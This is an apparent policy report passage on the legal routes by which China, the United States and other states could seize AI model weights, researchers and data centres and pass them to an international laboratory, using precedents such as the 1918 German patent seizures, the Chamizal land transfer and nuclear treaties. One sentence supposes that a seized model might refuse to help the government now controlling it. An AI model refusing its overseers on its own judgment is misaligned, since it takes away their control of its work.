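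Even where a company can sue, Article 56 of the Administrative Litigation Law lets the government carry out its decision while the case is heard, unless the court suspends it. Under Article 74, a judge who finds the decision unlawful can leave it in place if cancelling it would seriously harm the state or the public. A developer that sued would therefore have little chance of stopping officials from copying its weights.

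A company also cannot ask a court to strike down a statute as unconstitutional. Article 67 of the Constitution gives the power to interpret the Constitution to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which also passes most statutes. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court relied on the constitutional right to education in a case about a stolen identity, but it withdrew that ruling in 2008. Companies can ask the Standing Committee to review a government regulation, but not a statute.

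Britain has no such review either. The larger difference is that British judges are independent of the government, while Chinese courts, according to Domino Theory, are not meaningfully independent of the Party. Chinese owners sometimes win disputes with local governments over land and compensation, but large technology companies have generally accepted penalties from central regulators without suing.

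### Can Beijing take what it wants?

Some observers think the law hardly limits the Chinese government. Yang Tai-yuan, the head of a Taiwanese security association, called the revised mobilization law "a blank check" in an interview that Domino Theory quotes. The Anbang and Manus cases support this view. In both, the government reversed private ownership arrangements worth billions of dollars and met no serious legal resistance.

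Others argue that the consequences of intervening restrain Beijing more than the law does. The Cairo Review made this point about researchers, and it also applies to investors. Alibaba's American shares lost about 80% of their value between October 2020 and October 2022, although Covid restrictions and the threat of removal from US exchanges also contributed. By 2025 the government was trying to win entrepreneurs back. President Xi Jinping invited Jack Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with business leaders that February, and a new law to promote private business took effect in May.

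The clearest sign that economic losses can restrain the Chinese government is its reversal on video game rules. In December 2023 a regulator proposed limits on spending in online games, and the game companies Tencent and NetEase lost about $80 billion in market value within a day. The government removed an official responsible for the rules and withdrew the draft the next month. But games have little to do with national security, and Beijing might well have accepted the same losses to secure an important AI model. It blocked the Manus deal even though this was likely to worry foreign investors in other Chinese start-ups.

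The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved from the United States to China. China has offered new visas and generous grants to change this. The figure shows that China has trouble attracting researchers, but not that state control is the reason, since pay, language and the reputation of American universities also matter. It also predates the 2026 travel limits.

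Rival agencies and local governments could also slow Beijing down. City governments compete for technology companies and depend on them for jobs and taxes, so Hangzhou has reason to protect DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are based there. Central agencies also have different aims. The planning agency wants a strong AI industry, while the internet regulator is responsible for controlling content. These conflicts can delay or soften a decision, but in Ant's case a Hangzhou company helped carry out the restructuring by investing in it.

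The state may also struggle to use private companies effectively, despite its legal powers. Domino Theory cites research finding that China has about 70% of the world's capacity to make drones, yet could meet only 60% of its own wartime needs, mostly because civilian companies are hard to organize for military work. Chips and researchers might be similarly hard to move into a state AI project, even if every company obeyed.

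On present evidence, China's leaders can probably take any physical asset or file inside the country if they consider doing so important enough. The drawbacks of a seizure seem to affect which method they choose and how long they wait. These drawbacks would limit them most if they needed researchers to keep producing new ideas.

A takeover of a healthy, profitable AI developer would best test whether Beijing can take what it wants. If it paid far below the market price and neither investors nor researchers reacted much, that would suggest it can. If the government abandoned an important AI security measure after investors or researchers objected, that would support the view that their reactions constrain it. Records of where new Chinese AI graduates go would also help if they were compared with records for graduates in other fields, because American visa rules affect both groups while the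 new travel limits fall mainly on people in AI and chips.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek has already published the weights of its main models, so the state would gain little by seizing those. It would want the unreleased models, the training code, the computers and above all the researchers. The state might be able to use the law on intelligence work to obtain a copy of a model. Regulators could also pressure the company by investigating it. InternetUA reports that China's internet regulator was examining DeepSeek and Moonshot in September over suspicions that they had passed users' queries to Claude.

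Liang controls DeepSeek, so officials would need to persuade or threaten only one person. A takeover would cause few direct losses to foreign investors. But the company's strength is a small team that Liang recruited, and the state would risk losing that strength if he stopped cooperating. A large government contract or a supply of scarce chips would probably work better than seizure.

Alibaba has more for the state to take, including one of China's largest cloud businesses, its own chip designs and the Qwen models, many of which it has published. Beijing could requisition Alibaba's Chinese data centres for a national project during a mobilization, or contract for their use at other times. Alibaba's managers are in China, so Beijing could also have them pass instructions to the group's foreign data centres, although the host governments could intervene.

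Alibaba's ownership structure gives Beijing a strong reason to ask for the company's computers and models instead of taking its shares. Investors around the world hold shares in a parent company registered in the Cayman Islands and listed in New York and Hong Kong. That company controls some of its Chinese businesses through contracts instead of shares, because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in those industries. The state could take the Chinese businesses and leave the foreign shareholders with a nearly empty parent company, but investors would then expect the same at every Chinese company with this structure.

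## What the seizure of German patents shows about capturing know-how

China's travel limits can keep AI researchers in the country, but they do not give the state what those researchers know. The United States had a similar problem when it seized thousands of German chemical patents at the end of the First World War and made them available to American companies. The companies gained the legal right to use the inventions but found that they could not make many of the products, because they lacked the know-how of the people who had used the inventions before.

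### How the Custodian took the patents

Before World War I, Americans bought about 90% of their dyes from Germany, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Colors of War* (2026). Britain's naval blockade cut off the supply, and within a year the price of sulfur black, a common dye, rose from 20 cents a pound to as much as $3. The shortage was also a military problem, because explosives factories use many of the same chemicals and skills as dye factories.

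Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the war. President Wilson appointed A. Mitchell Palmer as Alien Property Custodian to take charge of enemy property in the country. The Chemical Foundation's *Legal Memoranda Relating to Enemy Patents Sold by the Alien Property Custodian* (1922) explains that the act at first made the Custodian a conservator who could sell property only to prevent waste. On March 28, 1918, Congress let him sell it as though he were the owner.

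Lawyers doubted that this covered patents, because the act had a separate licensing procedure for them. Anyone who bought a seized company therefore risked getting a factory without the right to use its processes. On November 4, 1918, a week before the fighting ended, Congress let the Custodian seize the patents too.

Palmer and the American chemical manufacturers then set up the Chemical Foundation, a company that would license the patents to American firms on equal terms and to the government for free. The manufacturers funded it, but trustees chosen by Palmer held all the votes. Francis Garvan, who succeeded Palmer as Custodian, was also the Foundation's president, so he signed the sale of the patents to a company he ran.

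In *Aims and Purposes of the Chemical Foundation Incorporated* (Palmer and Garvan, 1919), Palmer reported selling the Foundation approximately 4,500 patents for $250,000, or about $56 each. The U.S. Supreme Court put the Foundation's total payment at $271,850 in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926). Counts of the patents vary, partly because the Custodian transferred more of them after the main sale. *Time* reported 4,800, while Sargeant and Creamer, in *Enemy Patents*, give about 5,100 of the 12,300 the government had seized.

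Palmer admitted that he had set the price "somewhat arbitrarily" and presumed that most of the patents were worthless. But he also wanted them so that the Foundation could sue people who imported patented dyes from Germany, which required no chemical skill. It could do this because many of the patents covered the dye itself as well as the method of making it.

### Why the government owed the owners nothing

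In July 1922 President Harding ordered the Custodian's office to get the patents back. Senators were alleging that rights worth $20 million had been sold for $250,000, according to the Auckland Star's *German Patents* (1922). The government sued the Foundation, claiming that manufacturers had deceived officials to protect a monopoly, and lost in all three courts.

The Supreme Court held that Congress can confiscate enemy property in wartime without paying for it. The German owners had no claim to the patents or to the proceeds, so it made no legal difference to them whether the price was fair. The peace treaty also barred their claims. In 1928 Congress let former owners recover property that the Custodian still held, but this did not help those whose patents he had sold.

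The Court assumed that the Foundation had paid far less than the patents were worth, and that the price would have been too low if the government had taken them from non-enemy owners by eminent domain. An American AI developer would therefore be entitled to the compensation that the Germans were denied. Investors from friendly countries would be too, because in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931) the Court held that the Fifth Amendment protected a Russian company whose shipbuilding contracts the government had requisitioned in 1917.

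The Trading with the Enemy Act is still in force, but since 1977 presidents have been able to invoke new powers under it only in wartime, and IEEPA covers other emergencies. In a war with China, the government could probably take the shares that people in China held in an American developer. Taking those shares would not make the developer an enemy or remove its other shareholders' right to payment.

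### What the patents left out

A patent must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. The German patents assumed skills that few American chemists had. The Saturday Evening Post describes them as general overviews rather than step-by-step recipes. Moser and Voena's *Compulsory Licensing* (2012) recounts that during the Chemical Foundation case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make the gout drug cinchophen from the German patents and failed.

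Some of the gaps in the German patents were deliberate. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertilizer and explosives, described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in detail but left out which catalysts to use and how to prepare them. American companies took nearly a decade to replicate the process.

Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green instead of blue, even though the company had more than patents to work from. A British firm that had bought a confiscated German plant had agreed to share its secrets, but Du Pont still needed several years of experiments. By late 1919 American companies could make only about a hundred more dyes than before the war, whereas German factories had sold more than 900 in the American market.

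Buying the whole factory did not solve the problem either. Palmer auctioned Bayer's American business for $5.31 million, about 20 times what the Foundation paid for its patents. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's drug patents and machinery but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The government had jailed or deported the German supervisors as security threats, and nobody else knew how to run the machines.

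Winthrop eventually got help from Bayer itself in return for half of Winthrop's profits. O'Reilly (2015), reviewing Kathryn Steen's *The American Synthetic Organic Chemicals Industry*, writes that American ignorance gave Bayer and the other large German firms a way back into the market. Within a decade, the German firms had recovered everything they lost in 1918.

### Hiring the people who knew

American companies had more success when they hired people. The easiest to recruit were already in the country, working for importers of German chemicals. According to *Confiscated commerce* (1995), many of these skilled employees moved into the new American industry when the import trade collapsed.

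A visit was sometimes enough to acquire know-how. In 1916 Herman Metz, the American agent for the German company Hoechst, wanted to make the syphilis drug Salvarsan and the anaesthetic novocaine in the United States. He sent his brother to Germany to ask for permission. Hoechst refused, but the brother came home knowing enough to start production.

In 1920 a Du Pont representative recruited four of Bayer's chemists in Germany for $25,000 a year each, about $450,000 in today's money. Dutch authorities stopped a trunk of their papers at the border, and prosecutors in Cologne issued arrest warrants. The newspaper report *Germans Call for Arrest of Chemists Who Fled to America* says the charges included breach of contract and betraying commercial secrets. One of the chemists, Joseph Flachslaender, replied that his contract had already expired.

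Two of the four reached America by ship. German police kept the other two under heavy surveillance, but American soldiers escorted them into the US-occupied part of Germany, and they reached Du Pont in 1921. Despite arrest warrants and police surveillance, Germany could not keep four people whose skills another country wanted.

### Slow gains for American inventors

Moser and Voena tested whether the seized patents helped American inventors in the long run. They collected 128,953 US patents granted between 1875 and 1939 in 19 classes of chemistry, which the patent office divides into 7,248 subclasses. American companies had licensed at least one seized patent in 336 of those subclasses, and the rest served as the comparison group. Tariffs and better chemistry teaching should have helped both groups, so if American patenting rose more in the 336 subclasses after 1918, the licences were a likely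 cause.

American inventors received about 0.15 more patents a year in subclasses with a licence than in those without one. The average subclass had 0.62 patents a year, so this is an increase of nearly 25%. Other methods give different figures, and the paper's summary puts the increase at about 20%.

The increase came late, first showing clearly in patents granted in 1927 and reaching full strength in those granted from 1931. Since the patent office took about three years to grant a patent, inventors began filing the applications for this later group around 1929, six to nine years after companies had obtained most of the licences. Palmer had reported that competent manufacturers expected to hold their own after five years without German competition.

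One weakness of the study is that companies chose which patents to license, and might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena looked for the same effect among French inventors, who could not get licences, and found none. They also got similar results when they counted every patent available for licensing, not just those that companies chose. But many patents belong to several subclasses, and when they counted only each patent's main subclass, the increase fell to about 8% and was no longer statistically significant. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that licensing helped than of how much it helped.

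Du Pont's patenting rose about four times as much with each licence it held as with each licence held by another company. This fits the idea that companies learned mainly by making the products, but does not prove it, because Du Pont chose which licences to take.

A seizure can therefore produce disappointing results for years and still help build an industry. The licences made it legal for American companies to start production, do it badly at first, and improve. Tariffs of nearly 30% from 1922 helped them survive while they learned. Palmer, who was not a neutral source, claimed that German exporters had cut the price of oxalic acid when an American factory opened and nearly doubled it when the factory shut. Universities also trained many more chemists in the 1920s.

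After the Nazis dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities in 1933, many moved to the United States, bringing with them skills that the German patents had left out. Moser and Voena later studied the chemists among them with Fabian Waldinger and found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Their two studies use different comparison groups, so the percentages do not show that people contributed more than patents.

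### The second seizure

In the Second World War the US government seized enemy patents early and kept them instead of selling them. Sargeant and Creamer, who worked for the new Custodian's office, report that the office took title to about 46,000 patents, patent applications and unpatented inventions. It licensed enemy-owned patents without royalties for a $15 fee, and sent out a travelling library with technical staff to explain them. An early survey found that companies had put 21% of the patents they licensed into production and were researching another 56%. The sample was small, and American chemists were far more skilled than they had been in 1919.

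The government also seized one of the dye plants a second time. Bayer's old plant in Rensselaer, New York, had returned to German control in the 1920s and become part of General Aniline and Film, a company tied to the German chemical combine I.G. Farben. In 1942 the US Treasury took about 97% of the company's shares and kept the business running. But a Swiss holding company claimed to be the real owner, which would have made the shares neutral property. The dispute lasted until a settlement in 1963, and the government sold its shares in 1965. Confiscation without payment depends on proving who the owner is, which could be just as slow for an AI developer with complicated foreign shareholdings.

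### How far the comparison fits AI

The table matches an AI developer's assets with their closest equivalents in the dye industry.

| AI asset | Closest equivalent around 1919 | Could a new team use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | None | Yes, at once, with suitable chips and software |
| Published papers and patents | The German patents | Yes, if the team already has the skills |
| Code and training records | The Bayer chemists' trunk of papers | Partly |
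| Data centre | Bayer's machinery | Yes, with experienced operators |
| Research team | The Bayer chemists | Only if its members agree to work |

The German patents are a poor guide to the immediate value of model weights. A patent gives a chemist instructions, often poor ones, for making something, whereas a copied model already works.

Building the next model is much more like making dyes in 1919. Hallard writes that people inside AI developers often get excellent experimental results for reasons they cannot explain, and make important decisions by judgement under time pressure. The company's files would record what the researchers chose, but often not why, or what they would try next. Hallard adds that developers train later models on data from their customers. A state running a copy of a model on its own secure computers would get much less of it.

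A new AI team would probably catch up faster than Du Pont did, because many skilled researchers work at other companies and much of the basic science is public. But even a year's delay would leave a state project well behind if its rivals kept going. A delay would matter less if member states had banned training outside the project, much as tariffs gave American dye makers time to learn.

### Why the state cannot make researchers stay

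The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a law that in effect made it a crime for a worker to take an advance on wages and then quit. Most American employment is "at will", meaning either side can end it at any time without giving a reason. Even when a researcher quits before a fixed term ends, a court will normally award the employer money rather than order the researcher to work.

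Taking over the company would only slightly increase the government's power to keep researchers at work. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld contempt fines against a union that went on strike while the government was running the coal mines. A judge might therefore stop an organized walkout at a nationalized developer, but could not stop researchers from resigning individually.

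Military conscription is the main exception. The Supreme Court held in 1918 that a draft is not involuntary servitude, and from 1950 the government drafted doctors under a special law. Congress could try something similar with AI researchers, though the researchers would argue that civilian research is not military service. Truman asked for power to draft striking railway workers in 1946, and the House agreed, but the Senate refused. Like a French requisition, a draft could not ensure that researchers did their best work.

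### What secrecy and incentives can do

The state has more power over what former employees disclose. If it nationalized a developer, it would own the company's trade secrets and could enforce its confidentiality agreements. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a federal court block a threatened disclosure but does not let it stop someone from taking a new job. In serious cases, disclosure can be a crime. Du Pont, which had once recruited Bayer's chemists, accused China of stealing its formula for a white pigment, and two engineers were convicted of economic espionage in 2014.

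Secrecy rules cannot make anyone share their know-how with a state project, so the government would also need incentives. It could keep the existing managers, exempt the laboratory from civil service pay limits, and pay bonuses to people who stay for several years. Money would have less effect on researchers who are already rich.

Researchers might join the project for access to its computing power. If it had most of the advanced chips and the law banned large training runs elsewhere, frontier-model researchers would have to join it, move abroad or change fields. This would give the government strong leverage over them without forcing anyone to work. The leverage would be weakest over those who objected to the takeover itself, since they might prefer to retire.

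### If AI takes over the research

The comparison with 1919 depends on know-how staying in people's heads, which is becoming less true as AI developers automate their own research. Hallard describes a feedback loop in which a better coding model helps its developer build the next model sooner. The German patents omitted steps and were no help in working them out, but officials could use a seized model to read the developer's code, suggest experiments and help run them.

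If models became good enough to do most of this work, copying the weights would also capture much of the know-how, and the state would mainly need enough chips to run the experiments. A model would still lack anything the staff had learned since its training and not written down. It might also refuse to help a government that had seized it.

A government could test this before relying on it, much as the 1923 trial tested the cinchophen patent. It could hire a capable team with no inside knowledge of a developer, pay the developer for access to an older model and its training code, and see whether the team could use them to train a better model. Governments would have less reason to worry about losing staff in a takeover if the team succeeded quickly, but good reason to negotiate with the researchers before seizing anything if it failed.

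## Whether seized assets can be handed to an international body

A state that acquired an AI developer's weights could run the models itself, but it would need further legal authority to put them into a joint project. A law that lets officials take property for national defence does not necessarily let them give it away. Congress has granted both powers together for ships, border land and foreign reserves, but not for software.

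### What US law requires for a transfer

The Constitution's Property Clause gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property. In *Royal Indemnity v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court said that officials can give up the government's property only if Congress has authorized them to. If the Pentagon obtained a model through a rated order, it could run the model but would need another statute before giving a copy to an international laboratory. The Pentagon might also lack the right to share the model, since agencies that buy commercial software usually get only the rights in the licence, and few licences let a customer share copies with foreign governments.

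A treaty can authorize some of these transfers without a statute. The leading decision is the D.C. Circuit's *Mickey Edwards v. James Earl Carter* (1978). Sixty members of the House of Representatives had sued to stop President Carter from conveying the Panama Canal to Panama by treaty, which required the consent of two-thirds of the Senate but no vote in the House. The court ruled against them, with one judge dissenting. It reasoned that the Property Clause says Congress "shall have Power" to dispose of property, but not that only Congress has that power, and that the framers had rejected a proposal to give the House a say in treaties ceding territory.

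The decision would be of limited help to a president. The D.C. Circuit noted that only a law can appropriate money, so a president could not use a treaty alone to pay a developer for its weights or to fund the project. The United States also owned the canal already, but it would have to take the weights from a private company before transferring them.

Since the House must vote on the money anyway, the simplest route is probably one ordinary statute that approves the international agreement, authorizes the taking and the transfer, and pays for both. The United States joined the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank under an ordinary statute in 1945. Under Senate rules, such a law usually needs 60 of 100 votes, fewer than the 67 a treaty needs if every senator votes.

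The transfer would also have to comply with export controls. The Commerce Department could require a licence by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. Under the deemed-export rule, a licence to ship the weights abroad might not cover foreign researchers who worked on the model inside the United States. Congress could exempt the project from these controls in the same statute.

### Whether a joint project is a public use

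The Fifth Amendment requires that private property be taken for "public use", and a developer might argue that taking its property for a foreign or joint recipient does not qualify. The best quotation for this argument is from *Kohl v. United States* (1876), a US Supreme Court case about land for a post office in Cincinnati. The Court wrote that a sovereign takes private property "for its own public uses, and not for those of another". But it was discussing whether a state could take land on the federal government's behalf, and it did not need the remark to decide the case.

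A recent pipeline case is more useful to the government. Federal regulators had let a company use eminent domain for a gas pipeline from Ohio to Michigan, although Canadian companies serving Canadian customers had booked 17% of its capacity. In *City of Oberlin v. FERC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit told the regulators to explain why export contracts should count in the pipeline's favour. In *City of Oberlin, Ohio v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Rao (2022) accepted their explanation, which was partly that the pipeline would support American jobs and production wherever the gas ended up. She did not decide whether the regulators could approve an export-only pipeline. One of the three judges joined only the part of the opinion that upheld the pipeline without counting the Canadian contracts.

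An international AI project would resemble the Ohio pipeline if Americans could use its models and had a vote in how it was run. Giving the weights to a body that excluded the United States would be more like the export-only pipeline, but no administration is likely to propose that. The public use requirement probably would not stop a transfer approved by Congress.

### Idle ships in 1941

In the spring of 1941, many foreign merchant ships lay idle in American ports, including Danish ships stranded since Germany occupied Denmark. Roosevelt (1941), in *Message to Congress on Requisitioning Idle Foreign Ships in American Waters*, explained that existing law let the government requisition American-owned ships but apparently not foreign ones. The US Congress then passed *Public Law 101* (1941), which let the president take either the title to idle foreign ships or only the use of them, "for such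 use or disposition as he shall direct". The government had to pay just compensation. It could buy or charter, but not requisition, ships that a foreign state owned and used only for sovereign purposes.

Congress funded the scheme with money it had appropriated for Lend-Lease, the programme for supplying Britain and other countries fighting Germany. Roosevelt's *Executive Order 8771* barred officials from transferring or leasing any of the ships to a government at war without his approval, so he evidently thought he could approve a transfer or lease. According to *U.S, Maritime Commission Appeal to Danish Seamen*, the commission took 39 Danish ships and assigned them to routes important for defence and "aiding the democracies". The act's wording is therefore good support for a power to pass on requisitioned property, but the Danish ships are mainly an example of the United States using that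 property itself.

The lawsuits over the Danish ships were mostly about money. In *The Rita Maersk* (1943), a Danish owner and its creditors agreed on a court order for the compensation, but the government objected that the owner legally counted as an enemy. A note to Acheson (1946), in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Minister in Denmark (Davis)*, puts the total paid to Danish owners at $40.7 million. Most of that came from contracts in 1946 and 1947, but some owners sued, and the two governments did not settle the last claims until 1958. Owners could take back their surviving ships if they wanted them. The US Code's *Emergency foreign vessel acquisition* still allows the government to take foreign ships, but it does not cover other assets.

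### Land in El Paso

The Chamizal settlement is the closest American precedent for taking private property to give it to another country. The Rio Grande, which forms the border at El Paso, shifted south in the nineteenth century, and Mexico claimed the land this left on the American side. The United States rejected a 1911 arbitration decision that largely favored Mexico, but in 1963 the two countries agreed to move the river.

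The Chamizal treaty provided for about 630 acres under American control to pass to Mexico "free of any private titles", according to the National Park Service's *The Chamizal Convention*. The treaty left the United States to pass the necessary legislation and acquire the land from its owners under American law before the transfer.

The *American-Mexican Chamizal Convention Act of 1964* authorized the US State Department to buy or condemn land "for transfer to Mexico" and approved up to $44.9 million for the project, including up to $4.2 million for payments beyond market value. Owners could claim moving costs and up to 30 days of lost profits. If a business property had nothing comparable on the local market, the owner could claim its value in use. Congress could make a similar offer for model weights, which also lack an ordinary market price, to give a developer less reason to fight a seizure.

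The government went to court to condemn some of the land, and in two 1968 cases the owners appealed jury awards to the Fifth Circuit. In *Tony Lechuga and Wife Lydia Lechuga v. United States*, a couple contested only the value of a vacant lot, for which a jury had awarded them $7,500. They wanted the value to include the benefit of a border crossing that the government had cancelled, and the court replied that "bubbles do burst". In *Amen Wardy v. United States*, the court affirmed an award of $500,000 for several tracts.

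A 1972 law in the US Code grants the same power to acquire land for transfer to Mexico, so the Chamizal act was not the only such law. But the United States was settling a border dispute in which Mexico had a serious claim to the land. No foreign state has a comparable claim to an American developer's weights, and a court could use that difference to narrow the precedent.

### Russian reserves and Ukraine

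After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russian state assets. Only about $4 billion to $5 billion of that is under American jurisdiction, according to Weatherall's *Introductory Note to the Rebuilding Economic Prosperity and Opportunity for Ukrainians Act*. The 2024 act lets the president confiscate the portion under American jurisdiction. Ownership passes first to the US government, which puts the money in a fund for Ukraine and may contribute it to an international compensation mechanism.

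The act sets conditions on both the seizure and the transfer. Before seizing anything, the president must certify that he has coordinated with the other G7 countries. Before money leaves the fund, he must give Congress at least 15 days' notice and certify that the recipient has a plan to account for the money. Anyone challenging a seizure has 60 days to sue and can raise only constitutional claims.

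No president has confiscated the assets, so no court has tested the act. Wilson (2026), in *US Congress Can Make Russia Pay for Its War Crimes*, describes both President Biden and President Trump as reluctant to confiscate them. The act is a useful model for a law that transfers property to an international body, but a poor guide to what an American company would have to accept, because the assets belong to a foreign state that Congress holds responsible for a war and the act offers Russia no compensation.

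### Nuclear material

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security. Under the plan, no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons first and would not give up its veto, so the plan failed.

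Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 during these talks and provided that any later international arrangement approved by the Senate or Congress would override conflicting parts of the act. Congress could put the same clause in a secrecy law for AI. But in 1946 the government would have been contributing its own near-monopoly, not the property of private companies.

Current law allows limited nuclear cooperation with other nations but has no equivalent for AI. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a formal agreement before the United States exports significant nuclear material or equipment. The president must submit the agreement to Congress, which normally has 90 days of session to block it. The other party must promise not to pass the material on without American consent. Section 124 lets the president make such arrangements with groups of nations, but only for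 civilian uses.

The Euratom Treaty of 1957 separates ownership from use. Under Article 86, the European Atomic Energy Community owns special fissile material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, in its member states. Companies that lawfully hold the material have an "unlimited right of use and consumption" under Article 87, subject to safeguards. The arrangement excludes military material. A treaty body could own model weights in the same way, while developers kept using them. This would suit a body that mainly inspected companies, but not one that was supposed to be the world's only developer.

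### From one developer to a treaty body

Suppose the United States and nine allies agree to create an AI laboratory in Geneva. One American developer refuses to sell its newest weights, and the US government wants to contribute a copy anyway. The table lists the legal steps in order, with the main risk at each.

| Step | Legal act | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The president signs an agreement creating the laboratory | Signing does not transfer anything |
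| 2 | Congress approves the agreement, or the Senate consents to it as a treaty | Too few votes |
| 3 | Congress authorizes officials to take the weights and give them to the laboratory | **Weakest step:** no existing law clearly does either |
| 4 | Congress appropriates money for compensation and running costs | A later Congress may stop the funding |
| 5 | Officials take a copy, and the government acquires title to it | The developer sues, arguing that they exceeded the act |
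| 6 | The Commerce Department licenses the export, if the act does not exempt it | The licence omits foreign staff |
| 7 | Officials deliver the copy to Geneva | A US court can no longer get it back |
| 8 | A court decides what the developer receives | The price is higher than Congress expected |

An administration without the votes for step 3 might try to combine a treaty with an order under the Defense Production Act. The developer would then have good arguments that the act does not cover weights a company has never supplied and does not authorize the president to give them to a foreign body. *Dames & Moore* would not help the government much, since the assets in that case belonged to a foreign state.

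The delivery in step 7 is the hardest step to reverse. International organizations generally have at least as much immunity in US courts as foreign governments, and their founding treaties often give them more. A developer that later proved the taking unlawful might recover money from the United States while the laboratory kept the model. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring a delay between taking the copy and delivering it, much like the notice period in the Ukraine act.

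The transfer could also make the taking more expensive. In the worked example on compensation, a secret copy cost $2 billion, while a copy that competitors could use cost $40 billion. If the allies let their own companies use the model, the developer would have a strong case for compensation closer to the larger sum.

If a developer agreed to contribute its weights, the government would not need a compulsory taking. The government would still need authority to spend money, and the parties would still have to comply with export controls, but the developer would have little reason to sue.

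### What other countries would need

In the United Kingdom, a treaty does not change anyone's property rights until Parliament legislates. The government must normally lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. One act could authorize the government to seize the assets, transfer them to the international body and pay their owners, and no court could strike it down.

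France and Germany would need their parliaments to approve the treaty by law. The legislation would also have to satisfy their constitutional courts on the purpose of the taking and the compensation. In 1986 France's Constitutional Council barred the state from selling public property below its value to buyers pursuing private interests, but that rule would not obviously apply to a public research body. EU export rules could apply if the body kept the weights outside the EU.

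China's government could sign the agreement, and the Standing Committee could ratify it and pass any law needed for the seizure at the same meeting. Officials would still need to approve the export of controlled technology or state secrets, but companies would have little chance of blocking a transfer in court.

### Title, licence, lease or joint custody

A government can contribute a model without giving up ownership of it. The ways of doing this differ mainly in what the recipient can do with the weights.

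| Arrangement | Who owns the copy | What the joint body can do |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of title | The joint body | Run it, change it and share it |
| Licence | The contributing state or the developer | Only what the licence allows |
| Lease | The contributing state | Use it for a fixed period |
| Joint custody | One state, or all members together | Run it only when enough members agree |

A US president could not avoid Congress by keeping title to seized assets and leasing them to an international body. Justia's *Property and Territory Powers of Congress* explains that in *United States v. Gratiot* (1840), the Supreme Court upheld leases of federal land and rejected the argument that Congress's power to dispose of property did not include leasing it. Leasing federal property therefore falls under the same clause as giving it away. A licence might also need authority from Congress, since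 it gives up part of the government's right to exclude others.

Congress might still find a loan easier to accept. A pending US Senate bill would let the president move frozen Russian money into the Ukraine fund to earn interest, without confiscating it. But a lease suits model weights less well than it suits a mine, because a laboratory that returns the file may still have copies. The owner would need to inspect the laboratory's computers and would still be relying partly on trust.

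Joint custody is more practical if the members want to use a model without each having a copy. They could encrypt the weights and split the key so that seven of ten states had to approve any use. The machines would still need the decrypted weights to run the model, so the members would also have to guard the building and secure the hardware. Belfield proposes concentrating frontier training at facilities with extensive security controls. If the contributed model ran at an American facility, the United States could let its partners use it without sending the weights abroad, but they would depend on American permission.

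The members would also have to agree on who controlled the project. In October 2026 the United States proposed that European countries release some frozen Russian assets into an arrangement that Washington would manage, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Washington wants Europe to unblock frozen Russian assets* (2026). A state asked to contribute its best model would have the same reason to ask who could give orders to the project's staff, whatever the project was called.

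### When a member withdraws

Under the general law of treaties, withdrawing from a treaty does not undo rights that the parties created while carrying it out. If the United States transferred title to a copy of the weights and then left, the joint body could normally keep the copy unless the treaty said otherwise. Other members might want that protection because a new US president might try to withdraw without asking Congress. President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan that way, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge without deciding whether he had the power.

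Nuclear agreements usually settle in advance what happens to material if a partner leaves or breaks the terms. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires most partners to let the United States demand its material back if they test a nuclear explosive or abandon international safeguards. When Britain left Euratom, the withdrawal agreement transferred Euratom's ownership of fissile material in Britain to the companies that had the right to use it. These arrangements work because nuclear material can be in only one place. With AI, a state could return its official copy of a model's weights and keep another, and its researchers would remember what they had learned from the model.

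A treaty could require a departing state to delete its copies of the model and let inspectors check its data centres. Inspectors could confirm that known machines no longer held the model, but could not rule out a copy on a hidden drive. Joint custody would give the remaining members more protection, because they could refuse to decrypt the model for a state that had never held a full copy. The country hosting the computers could still seize the building. The American report behind the Baruch Plan proposed spreading dangerous nuclear plants among several countries, so that no state could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory. An AI project could spread its computers across countries in the same way, though this might slow its largest training runs.

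The remaining members could still deny a departing state later models and access to the project's chips. That would be a serious loss if the project was far ahead and its models improved every few months. It would deter a state much less if that state had copied a model that could do most AI research on its own.
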